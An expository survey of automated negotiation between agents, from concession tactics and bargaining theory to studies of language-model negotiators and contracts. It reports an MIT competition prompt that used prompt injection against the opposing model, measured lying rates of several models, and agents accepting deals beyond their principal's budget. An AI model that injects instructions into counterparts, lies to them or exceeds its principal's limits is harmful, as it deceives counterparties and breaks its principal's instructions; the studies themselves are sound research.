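In *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, Sierra, Faratin and Jennings designed concession tactics for agents that don't know each other's values or even whether an acceptable deal exists. Their test case was a British Telecom process for quoting the price of a new network, in which software agents for the sales, design, legal and surveying departments negotiated over deadlines, quality and price.

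Time-dependent tactics move an agent from its opening offer to its reservation value as its deadline approaches. In a simple version, the agent has covered a fraction (*t*/*T*)<sup>1/*β*</sup> of that distance at time *t*, where *T* is the deadline and *β* controls the pace. An agent with *β* below 1 concedes very little until near the end. Sierra and colleagues call this a Boulware tactic, after a General Electric executive known for making one firm offer. An agent with *β* above 1, called a Conceder, makes most of its concessions early.

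Suppose A first asks for 8 machine-hours but would accept as few as 4. Halfway to the deadline, A would ask for 7.9 hours with *β* = 0.2, 6 hours with *β* = 1, and 4.5 hours with *β* = 5. An agent accepts any offer at least as good for it as the counter-offer it was about to make, so it may accept an offer late that it would have refused earlier.

Other tactics respond to the supply of a resource or imitate the opponent. For example, when a buyer raises its offer from £10 to £12, an imitating seller lowers its price by the same £2, from £25 to £23. An agent can also combine tactics by taking a weighted average. In an example from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings's *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, an agent gives time three times the weight of imitation. If its time tactic alone would lead it to ask for 7 hours and its imitative tactic for 5, it would ask for 6.5.

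Two agents that use time-dependent tactics with the same deadline will always reach a deal if one exists that both would accept. But Sierra and colleagues note that two agents that only imitate each other might negotiate forever without a time limit.

Researchers have tested negotiating strategies in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition every year since 2010, according to its website (ANAC, 2026). In the usual format, described in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), every agent negotiates with every other agent under a fixed protocol and deadline. Each deal covers several issues, and the agents do not know each other's preferences.

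A simple strategy can beat sophisticated ones. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (Zhang et al., 2026) cites MiCRO, a strategy by Dave de Jonge that neither learns nor tries to model its opponent. It ranks all possible deals by its own preferences and moves down the list only when the opponent makes a new offer. MiCRO beat the strongest entrants from four years of the competition, but it did so by exploiting regularities in the test problems, so the result may not hold for negotiation in general.

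Firm strategies can also score well on average while often getting nothing. In the small run reported in SCML's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026), a simple Boulware agent ranked first of five, with an average score of 5,075. But it scored zero in at least a quarter of its 280 negotiations, probably because many ended without a deal. The runner-up averaged 4,862 and never scored below 446. A principal with one important negotiation might well prefer the runner-up.

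The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has moved towards harder problems. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that make several deals or negotiate with several partners at once in a supply chain. In ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, agents now earn points for misleading their opponents as well as for the deals they make.

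### Exchanging reasons

An offer shows what an agent wants but not why. In argumentation-based negotiation, agents also give reasons for their offers and challenge each other's reasons. An agent may threaten the other, promise a favour later, appeal to precedent or usual practice, or argue that a deal is in the other's own interest. Kraus developed a logical model of this process with Katia Sycara and Amir Evenchik in 1998.

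Agents that explain their reasons can find deals they would miss by only trading offers. If B asks for 7 machine-hours, A learns only that B wants more than A has offered. If B explains that it has one four-hour job due today and other work that can wait, A can propose 4 hours today and some time tomorrow. If A explains that it needs the machine for its graphics card, B may know of an idle machine with the same card that A could use instead, which would end the conflict.

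Smith's Contract Net includes a basic form of this. A manager can assign a task directly to a computer without asking for bids, but a computer that refuses must give a reason. If it lacks the instructions for that type of task, the manager can send them. If it is ineligible, the manager has to find another computer.

Arguments can also mislead, as the Rust agent's proposal of a tournament did in Anthropic's turf war. The other agents could tell whether the proposal sounded fair, but not why the Rust agent had made it. Argumentation works best when agents can check each other's reasons, as A could if B showed it the deadline on B's four-hour job.

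### Time, numbers and alternatives

A and B needed five rounds to agree under Zeuthen's rule. If each round of delay reduced the value of the machine's time by a tenth, the 76 they shared would be worth about 50, compared with 72 for an immediate equal split.

Concession protocols also assume that the value of a deal does not change during the talks. Endriss cites the objection that perishable goods lose value over time, so a buyer may do better to lower its offer as the talks go on, which the monotonic concession protocol does not allow.

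A deadline can give most of the value to whoever makes the last offer. Suppose agents A and B take turns proposing how to divide 76, with A going first and each having a discount factor of 0.9 per round. With only one round, A can offer B almost nothing and keep about 76. With two rounds, B could keep almost everything in the second, so A has to offer B 68.4 at the start and keeps 7.6. With three rounds, A makes the last offer and keeps about 69. Without a deadline, A would get 40. An operator that sets a seemingly neutral limit on the number of rounds may therefore be deciding which agent gets most of the value.

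Negotiation becomes much harder with more than two agents. There are 11 ways to divide ten machine-hours between two agents in whole hours, but 92,378 ways to divide them among ten. Letting agents deal in pairs does not always help, because they can miss a deal that would benefit all of them. Endriss describes three agents in a circle, each holding its second choice of three items, with its favourite held by the neighbour on its left and its least favourite by the neighbour on its right. In any swap between two of them, one agent would get its least favourite item, so it would refuse. A deal among all three could give each agent its favourite.

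It isn't clear what counts as a concession in a larger group. It could be an offer that is better for every other agent, for at least one of them, or for the others in total. Endriss examined seven such definitions. If a concession must benefit every other agent, there may be no valid concession left to make, even if all the agents are willing to concede. If it only has to benefit one of them, an agent can alternate between two offers forever. Agents can also no longer check most kinds of concession for themselves, because they don't know how much the others' utilities have changed.

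Bargaining also does not remove differences in power between the agents. Suppose A could rent a machine elsewhere that is worth 32 to it, while B has no alternative. Nash's solution would give A about 7.7 of the ten hours instead of 6, even though A never rents the other machine. With side payments, the agents would set aside A's 32 and split the remaining 44 equally, leaving A with 54 and B with 22.

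This calculation is reasonable if the talks might collapse by accident and leave A with the rented machine, but it is less convincing if A has to choose to leave. In Rubinstein's model, two equally patient agents that can exchange offers quickly would get about 38 each, so A's threat to leave for 32 would not be credible. A's alternative would help it only if it were worth more than 38.

Agents can also gain by making the other side's alternative to agreement worse. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to include such threats. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the players' actions affect each other's payoffs for as long as they disagree, and found that there can then be many possible outcomes instead of the single one Rubinstein predicted. Agents that can lock each other out of a machine while they negotiate are in a similar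 position, so bargaining theory may not predict how they will divide it.

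## Private information in negotiation and how language-model agents bargain

Nash and Rubinstein assumed that each agent knows what a deal is worth to the other. When values are private, each agent can gain by misstating its own value. In the 1980s, economists proved that this makes some loss unavoidable under any protocol, even if the agents are perfectly rational. Language-model agents are not, and in experiments they also lose value in other ways, such as by accepting deals worse than walking away.

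### What private values cost

Suppose A owns one machine-hour and B wants to buy it. The hour is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 12 to each agent, and each agent knows only its own value. B should get the hour whenever B values it more than A does. If that always happened, their combined gain would average 2 per meeting, counting meetings without a trade as 0.

In a simple protocol, A writes down an asking price while B writes down a bid. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. B can do better by bidding less than the hour is worth to it. If B values the hour at 10 and A is honest, B gains 2.1 on average by bidding 10, but 2.8 by bidding 6.7. The lower bid loses some trades but gets B a better price in the rest. A has a similar reason to ask for more than the hour is worth to it.

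Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, found an equilibrium for this protocol. With values from 0 to 12, the agents follow these rules:

B's bid = ⅔ × B's value + 1

A's asking price = ⅔ × A's value + 3

B's rule comes from weighing two effects of raising its bid *b* slightly. A's asking prices are spread evenly between 3 and 11, so a higher bid wins B a few more trades, each worth B's value *v* minus *b*. It also adds half the increase to the price of every trade B would have made anyway. B should stop raising its bid when the two effects balance, at *v* − *b* = (*b* − 3) ÷ 2, which gives the rule above.

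If A values the hour at 6, it asks for 7. If B values it at 10, B bids 7.67 and they trade at 7.33. If B values it at 8, B bids only 6.33, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 2 in total. B's bid reaches A's asking price only if B's value is at least 3 higher than A's, so the agents lose every trade worth less than 3, which is a quarter of the range.

To calculate the total loss, let *g* be the gain from a trade as a fraction of the range. Its probability density is 1 − *g*, so small gains are more likely than large ones. The average gain is the integral of *g*(1 − *g*), which is 1/6 over all worthwhile trades (*g* from 0 to 1) and 9/64 over the trades the agents make (*g* from 1/4 to 1). The agents therefore capture 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but only the least valuable ones.

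### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A better protocol might seem able to recover the missing 16%. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no protocol for one buyer and one seller can have all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the agents trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does.
- Incentive compatibility: honesty is each agent's best strategy if the other is honest.
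- Individual rationality: neither agent expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own value is.
- Budget balance: no outsider has to add money.

The theorem assumes that the agents care only about their expected profit, that their values are independent, and that each value can fall anywhere in a continuous range. The two ranges must also overlap, so that neither agent can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Longer talks or cleverer strategies do not avoid the result, because a rule to which both agents honestly report their values can reproduce any equilibrium of any protocol. A proof about honest reporting therefore covers every protocol.

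Getting both agents to report their values honestly costs money. B has no reason to understate its value if its price does not depend on its own report, so an efficient rule can charge B the lowest bid that would still have won, which is A's value. By the same reasoning, the rule has to pay A the highest asking price that would still have sold, which is B's value. If A values the hour at 6 and B values it at 10, B pays 6, A receives 10, and someone else has to supply the other 4. This subsidy equals the whole gain from each trade, or 2 per meeting on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no efficient rule can work with a smaller average subsidy when the values are spread as in this example. They also showed that without outside money, no protocol can achieve more than 27/32 of the possible gains in this case.

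A much simpler rule does nearly as well. If the machine's operator fixes the price at 6 and each agent can only accept or refuse, neither can gain by lying. They trade when A values the hour below 6 and B values it above 6, which captures 75% of the possible gains. An operator may well prefer this to a protocol that captures 84% but requires both agents to calculate how much to exaggerate.

The loss can disappear when the theorem's conditions fail. If A's value is always below 4 and B's is always above 8, a fixed price of 6 works every time. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, proved that an efficient rule also exists if the agents start with fairly equal shares. If two agents' values per hour are distributed as in the example and are the same for every hour, such a rule exists only when neither agent starts with more than about 79% of the time.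 An agent with an equal share doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling, so it has less reason to overstate or understate its value. Operators can therefore reduce the problem by giving each agent half of the machine's time before letting them trade.

### Hidden and invented tasks

Agents can also lie about what work they have to do. Rosenschein and Zlotkin studied this in problems where agents reduce their work by exchanging tasks. Suppose A and B deliver letters from the same depot, return to it afterward, and want to drive as little as possible. B has a letter for a farm 4 km to the north. A has one for a village 3 km to the north, on the road to the farm, and one for a house 1 km to the south. Working alone, each would drive 8 km. If they cooperate, one takes both northern letters and drives 8 km, and the other takes the southern letter and drives 2 km. They toss a coin for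 the short trip, so each drives 5 km on average.

But suppose A hides its letter for the southern house. A then seems to need only a 6 km trip to the village, so it can't reasonably accept an 8 km trip to the farm. The only remaining deal is for B, which passes the village anyway, to take A's letter there. A secretly drives 2 km to the house, and its lie has saved it 3 km on average at B's expense.

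Drawing lots for who delivers all the declared letters removes this advantage. The odds are set to maximise the product of the agents' savings, as in Nash's solution. If A is honest, each agent has a 50% chance of driving the whole 10 km, so A again averages 5 km. If A hides the southern letter, it appears to save less by cooperating, and its chance of having to deliver the declared letters falls to 3/8. A then drives 10 km with probability 3/8 and 2 km otherwise, which also averages 5 km.

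An agent can also gain by inventing a task. Suppose both agents have letters for a village 4 km to the north and another 3 km to the south. They would normally toss a coin for the shorter trip and average 7 km. If A claims to have another letter for a house 2 km beyond the southern village, the sensible plan is to send A south, and A drives only 6 km there and back because the house does not exist. Under the lottery, however, the invented letter makes A seem to gain more from cooperating, so A has to make the whole round 61% of the time and averages 8.6 km.

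Rosenschein and Zlotkin proved that, in a class of problems that includes deliveries on roads without loops, an agent can't gain under the lottery by hiding a task or inventing one. If the roads have loops, hiding a task still doesn't help, but inventing one can if the agent can produce a fake letter when asked to show it.

### Warmth, dominance and failed deals

A language-model agent is unlikely to solve for an equilibrium before each offer, and its behaviour depends partly on its prompt. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested many prompts in a competition at MIT with 278 participants from more than 40 countries. Their agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, and each agent met every other agent twice in each scenario. The competition produced 180,098 negotiations, including those in a preliminary round.

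The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (how firmly the agent should assert its own interests). Warm agents did better on every main measure. They got more for themselves, created more total value in the negotiations over several issues and left their opponents more satisfied. Dominant agents also claimed more value in the price negotiation.

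Warmth helped mainly by preventing impasse, where talks end without a deal. When negotiations over several issues ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. Reaching more deals can make up for earning less from each. For example, an agent that gets 60% of the value in its deals but fails to reach one a third of the time averages 40%, while an agent that gets 50% but fails a tenth of the time averages 45%.

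An agent can be both warm and dominant, since it can be friendly and still firm. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article about a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Walsh quotes the paper's co-author Jared Curhan as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. An agent with poor alternatives may stay in the talks however badly the other behaves.

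Two of the most successful prompts used methods specific to AI. One had the agent analyse its goals, limits and likely trade-offs at length before negotiating and hide this reasoning from its opponent. It earned the most points in negotiations over several issues and ranked second for opponents' satisfaction. The other used prompt injection, an attack on the opposing model's instructions, to learn the other side's position. It was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for opponents' satisfaction.

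The competition does not prove that adding warmth to a prompt will improve negotiation results. Participants wrote their own prompts, so those who asked for warmth may also have given their agents better instructions in other ways. The satisfaction ratings came from AI agents, although these correlated moderately well with human ratings. Each negotiation was also a single encounter, so agents had no reputation to protect.

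### Language models and business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 language models with students from an MBA negotiation course. The researchers collected 167 sessions involving students and more than 25,000 negotiations between models, each with up to six rounds of free-form messages. Every agreement had an exact value for each side, so they could measure how much value a pair created separately from how the pair divided it.

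In a job negotiation over several issues, 23 pairs of students achieved an average of 87.4% of the highest possible joint gain. Two copies of the same model achieved between 75.4% and 97.0%, depending on the model and its prompts:

| Model | Standard prompt | With added tracking and planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
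| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The additional prompts made an agent plan each round and keep track of what the other side seemed to want. They helped weaker models most, and no model given these prompts did significantly worse than the students.

GPT-5 also negotiated directly against students. In a property sale where only the price was negotiated, GPT-5 as the buyer got 60.3% of the joint gain in a balanced set of 68 sessions. In a separate negotiation over a job, with 40 balanced sessions, students got 53.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students had been coached on multi-issue negotiation just before the job task, so it is unclear whether the type of task or the coaching helped them. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

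Models also lied often. With standard prompts, the lie rate was 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 11.3% for Grok-4, as judged by other language models whose ratings the researchers checked against human ones. Lying was more common when only the price was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23.3% in negotiations over several issues and 50.4% over price alone, and o4-mini-high's rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents negotiating only over price have little to say that the other side can check, and claims about costs, urgency or another offer are easy to invent.

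Agents that lied more did only slightly better. An agent whose lie rate relative to its opponent's was one standard deviation higher got about 1.9 percentage points more of the joint gain. An agent whose relative reputation score was higher by a similar amount got about 1.8 points less. These are correlations from agents that would not meet the same opponent again with any memory of the lie.

### Why more information can make a market worse

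In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing each agent the other's true value solves the problem of agents lying about their values. They used ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. They kept the markets and rules the same and changed only what the agents knew about each other. In most tests, all the agents in a market were copies of one model.

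In the trading game, two agents swapped units of two goods without money. Each knew what both sides owned, but not always how much the other valued the goods. In the auctions, three buyers each submitted one bid and three sellers each submitted one asking price, all simultaneously. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, until the auction reached a pair whose bid was below the asking price and stopped.

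The table compares agents that knew only rankings with agents that also knew exact values. In the trading game, the ranking showed which good the other agent preferred. In the auctions, it showed the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs. Results are shares of the highest possible total gain.

| Setting | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
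| Trading | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trading | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trading | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

An agent deciding alone can't lose from more information, because it can ignore what it doesn't need. In a negotiation, however, the other agent may use the information to demand more. Suppose a seller has a cost of 20 and a buyer values the good at 80. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 60 and the seller might ask for 40, and they trade at 50. If both know both figures, the buyer may bid 30 because it knows the seller would still profit, and the seller may ask for 70 because it knows the buyer would still gain, so they miss a trade worth 60.

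In the auctions, sellers running on every model asked for prices further above their costs when they had exact values, and buyers running on nine of the ten models bid further below their values. Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 agents still submitted prices that matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains. But trades often failed because the buyer bid less than the seller asked. The losses were largest in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, because both sides had more gain to try to claim.

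Disclosure therefore removes the obstacle in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because agents that know each other's values can see when a deal is worthwhile. But they still have to choose the same price from the many that would suit both, and in a one-shot auction they can't revise a demand that turns out to be too high.

In the trading game, agents could revise their offers but had no money with which to divide the gains. An agent that wanted a larger share had to give fewer units in return, even if the other agent valued those units more, so greed reduced the total gain. In markets where the second agent, running GPT-6 Sol, had more opportunity to do this, exact values raised its gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum and lowered its partner's by 22.5.

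Weaker traders such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 benefited from exact values because they had been missing good swaps. In more complicated markets, with ten goods instead of two, exact values improved the results of nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Information seems to help most when agents have trouble finding a good deal, and to hurt most when the good deal is obvious and they only have to divide it.

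Agents that know each other's exact values can also reach more agreements but less equal ones. In a separate test, Erdogan and colleagues had one buyer and one seller bargain over a price, and scored each deal from 0 to 1 for how evenly it divided the gain. GPT-5.1 agents with four messages reached a deal in 70% of cases when they knew only whether a profitable price existed, and in 93.3% when they knew both values. But the average score fell from 0.84, equivalent to a 70–30 split, to 0.24, equivalent to a 94–6 split.

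With exact values and only one offer allowed, GPT-5.1 sellers came very close to what bargaining theory predicts, getting 97.3% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when they could only reply. Allowing more messages made the results more equal for several models, but Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7% when they moved first in six-message talks.

The researchers chose small markets to test particular features, so the size of these losses may not carry over to real markets. The loss in auctions also occurred when different models met. When the researchers paired four of the models with one another, all six pairings did worse on average with exact values, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. An operator should therefore test a disclosure rule with the models that will use it. A possible compromise is to give the exact values only to a neutral mediator. Erdogan and colleagues tried this in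 the trading game, with a mediator that aimed for the highest total gain and deals that both agents had to accept, and the results were close to the best possible.

### Deals that exceed the principal's limits

Some agents accept a deal below their own reservation value, which is a worse result than either theory or a mistake about the other side would suggest. *The art of the automated negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an agent whose user wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900. It may have treated the discount as success and overlooked the budget.

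Such failures are uncommon in the stronger models but still occur. In *PieArena*, with standard prompts, ERNIE-4.5 respected its walk-away value 95.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.5%. These rates may be higher than those of language models in general, since Zhu and colleagues had screened out candidates that failed to walk away when no good deal existed. In Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss 8.9% of the time when it knew nothing about the other side's value, and 5.6% of the time when it knew whether a profitable price existed. It never did so when given exact values for both sides.

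Arithmetic errors may be part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 calculated the value of its deals correctly only 5.4% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-5.2. An agent that can't work out what an offer is worth may unknowingly accept one that breaks its limit.

When the limit is a number, a principal can use a separate program to check each deal before it becomes binding and reject any above the budget, rather than rely on the model to respect the limit. In the iPhone case, this would have blocked the purchase at $900. The check works less well when the limit depends on things the principal never wrote down.

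An agent can also reveal its limit to the other side. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs the higher limit to know when to walk away, but a seller that learns it can demand nearly $1,000. Keeping the limit in the checking program instead of the agent's prompt would make it harder to extract through conversation. But the agent would then negotiate with less guidance, and a patient seller could still find the limit by seeing which prices the program rejects.

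### When one agent is stronger

A stronger agent can take value from a weaker one without breaking any limit. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then traded for them with a budget of $100, without consulting them again. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

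Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of this market to compare models. In the real market and one of the copies, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus agents made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

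The people with weaker agents mostly did not notice. Someone who sells a bicycle for $38 usually has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65. Participants rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

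Instructions mattered much less than the model. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not sell significantly more often, get significantly higher prices after accounting for the prices they had asked for, or pay significantly less. Prompt wording did make a difference in the MIT competition, but participants there wrote detailed prompts and could test them first, while Anthropic's volunteers only described their preferences in a short interview. With 180,000 negotiations, the MIT researchers could also detect much smaller effects.

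In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled follow-up, employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for one they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. But the markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, which a stronger negotiator can't fully make up for. After a chat of about five minutes, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, though random guessing would agree on 50%.

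The size of the advantage varies between studies. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in retail negotiations than when the two agents were equally capable. It also warns that suppliers with few resources could lose millions as large companies automate their purchasing, because even a small percentage adds up. Yale University has since announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, but the release did not name the models or the best performer, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

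The principal bears these losses, and ordinary measures of efficiency can miss them. If a weak agent pays $25 for an item that a strong one would have bought for $20, the seller gains the $5 the buyer loses, so the total value stays the same. A marketplace operator who tracks only total value or the number of completed deals will not notice the loss. To measure it, the operator would have to rerun some negotiations with a different model on one side, as Anthropic did.

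Developers also have to decide how hard an agent should press its advantage. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that before Anthropic sends its own agents into such negotiations, it is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. Professional rules limit what lawyers may do for a client, while an agent's limits depend largely on its developer and its principal. A principal who pays for a strong agent may not want it to hold back.

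A marketplace could give everyone the same model, but it can't easily stop people from using their own. It could instead limit haggling by fixing prices or using auctions in which bidding honestly is the best strategy. A stronger model would then gain less at the other side's expense, although it might still be better at working out what its owner wants.

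## Making agreements hold: repetition, reputation, contracts and threats

After two agents agree on a deal, each may gain by breaking it. Suppose A and B share a disk, and each promises to delete its temporary files after every job. Deleting the files costs an agent 1 and is worth 2 to the other. If neither deletes anything, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping the promise counts as cooperating and breaking it as defecting. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

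| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating. Promising again does not help, because breaking a promise carries no penalty. *CoopEval* also rules out letting one agent commit to its action first and having a third party recommend actions, because defecting still gives a higher payoff in both cases.

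### Repetition

If A and B expect to meet again, each can punish the other's defection later. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *δ*, and both agents follow the grim trigger rule, under which an agent cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever.

An agent that defects gains 1 in that round, getting 3 instead of 2, but loses 1 in every later round, getting 1 instead of 2. On average, *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*) more rounds will follow, so defecting brings no net gain if this number is at least 1, which requires *δ* to be at least one half. At *δ* = 0.8, the value *CoopEval* used in its experiments, four more rounds follow on average, so a defector gains 1 and loses an average of 4.

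The agents must not know which round is the last. If they know that it is round 20, both will defect in that round because neither can be punished afterwards. Cooperating in round 19 then earns nothing in round 20, so they defect in round 19 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Under the grim trigger, if a network fault stops one agent from deleting its files, both agents will defect from then on. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's last move, did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980 and needs the same probability of one half in this game. But after a single mistake, two tit-for-tat agents take turns defecting and average 1.5 per round. Agents could instead punish a defection for two rounds and then forgive it. This milder punishment deters less, so *δ* would have to be at least 0.62.

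Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because both agents always defecting is also an equilibrium. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma run by Anthropic, the agents could talk to each other but all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total rewards.

### Reputation

Agents that change partners every round may never meet the same defector twice, so other agents have to punish it. They can only do that if they know what it did.

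A list of past defections is not enough to enforce agreements, because it doesn't show which defections were punishments. Suppose C defects against A and then meets B, which punishes C by defecting. If D meets B next and sees only that B defected, D will punish B. An agent that foresees this may prefer to cooperate with C, which lowers its payoff by 1 now but keeps its record clean. If most agents do the same, C goes unpunished and other agents have little reason to keep their promises.

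A better rule, called "standing", distinguishes punishment from betrayal. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner that is also in good standing. B keeps its good standing because C had already lost its own. To apply the rule, D needs to know whom B faced and whether that agent was in good standing. That depends in turn on whom C had faced, so in principle D may need the whole history.

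*CoopEval* proves that standing can sustain cooperation if agents see this fuller history and are likely enough to play again. If they see only each partner's own past moves, cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium, but it may depend on punishments that agents would not want to carry out. The language models in the benchmark nevertheless cooperated slightly less with the fuller history, perhaps because it was harder to use.

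Reputation also requires an identity that an agent can't easily discard. Anthropic observes that today's agents enter markets with "no reputation to lose". A principal can restart a badly behaved agent under a new name in seconds, so attaching the agent's record to the principal would probably be safer.

### Contracts

A contract can change the payoffs directly, even if the agents meet only once. Suppose A and B sign a contract that requires an agent that defects to pay the other a fine of 2. If both defect, the fines cancel out.

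| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. Cooperation is the dominant action for both agents, so neither has to trust or predict the other. Any fine above 1 would work, because defecting gains an agent exactly 1. Both agents should be willing to sign, since the contract raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 2.

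The agents have to agree to the contract together. *CoopEval* cites a proof by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments promised by each agent separately do not produce cooperation in this dilemma. The agents can also bargain over the terms. A could demand an extra 0.9 per round from B, and B would still do better by signing because it would get 1.1 instead of 1. In *CoopEval*'s tests, contracts produced more cooperation than repetition or reputation. However, contracts only work if the agents can transfer something they both value and somebody can collect the fine.

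### What a contract leaves out

A fine is useful only if the contract describes the right behaviour. Suppose an agent should usually delete its temporary files, but after a crash the other agent needs them to find the fault. A contract that requires deletion after every job will sometimes make the agent destroy that evidence. If the contract makes an exception for crashes but nobody can verify them, the agent can avoid the work by falsely reporting a crash.

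Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, use the term "cell" for a set of situations that a contract cannot distinguish. A cell is "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in all its situations. In the example, normal jobs and crashes form such a cell. If deleting the files gives the agents a total of 4 after a normal job and 2 after a crash, and keeping them gives 2 and 4, then a contract that always requires deletion loses 2 in each crash compared with keeping the files. If one job in ten crashes, the average loss is 0.2 per job, and a larger fine does not reduce it.

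Huang and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable under every contract, but they rely on the strong assumption that, whatever the contract, there are situations in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium for self-interested agents. The loss follows almost directly from this, so the important question is when the assumption holds. They show that it holds in social dilemmas if the available evidence looks the same whether or not an agent has defected. It also holds if the largest possible fine is smaller than the gain from defecting. With a maximum fine of 0.5, for example, A would still gain 0.5 by leaving its files on B's disk.

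Economists disagree about how much incomplete contracts matter. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties can avoid the resulting loss by basing a contract on payoffs instead of events, if they can forecast the payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Critics doubt that real parties can do either reliably.

Huang and colleagues also tested five language models in prisoner's dilemmas with hidden effort. Each agent chose whether to cooperate and whether to work hard, but a contract could only depend on the first choice. Agents could negotiate a contract that a program enforced, negotiate one that nobody enforced, or have no contract. The table shows how often they reached the outcome with the highest total:

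| Agents' instructions | Enforced contract | Unenforced contract | No contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 38.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| No instruction on whose payoff to maximise | 87.3% | 88.7% | 9.2% |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

With an enforced contract, selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time but often saved effort on things the contract did not cover. In a simpler version without hidden effort, the gap between selfish agents and those working for the group fell from 60 percentage points to 16, which was not statistically significant.

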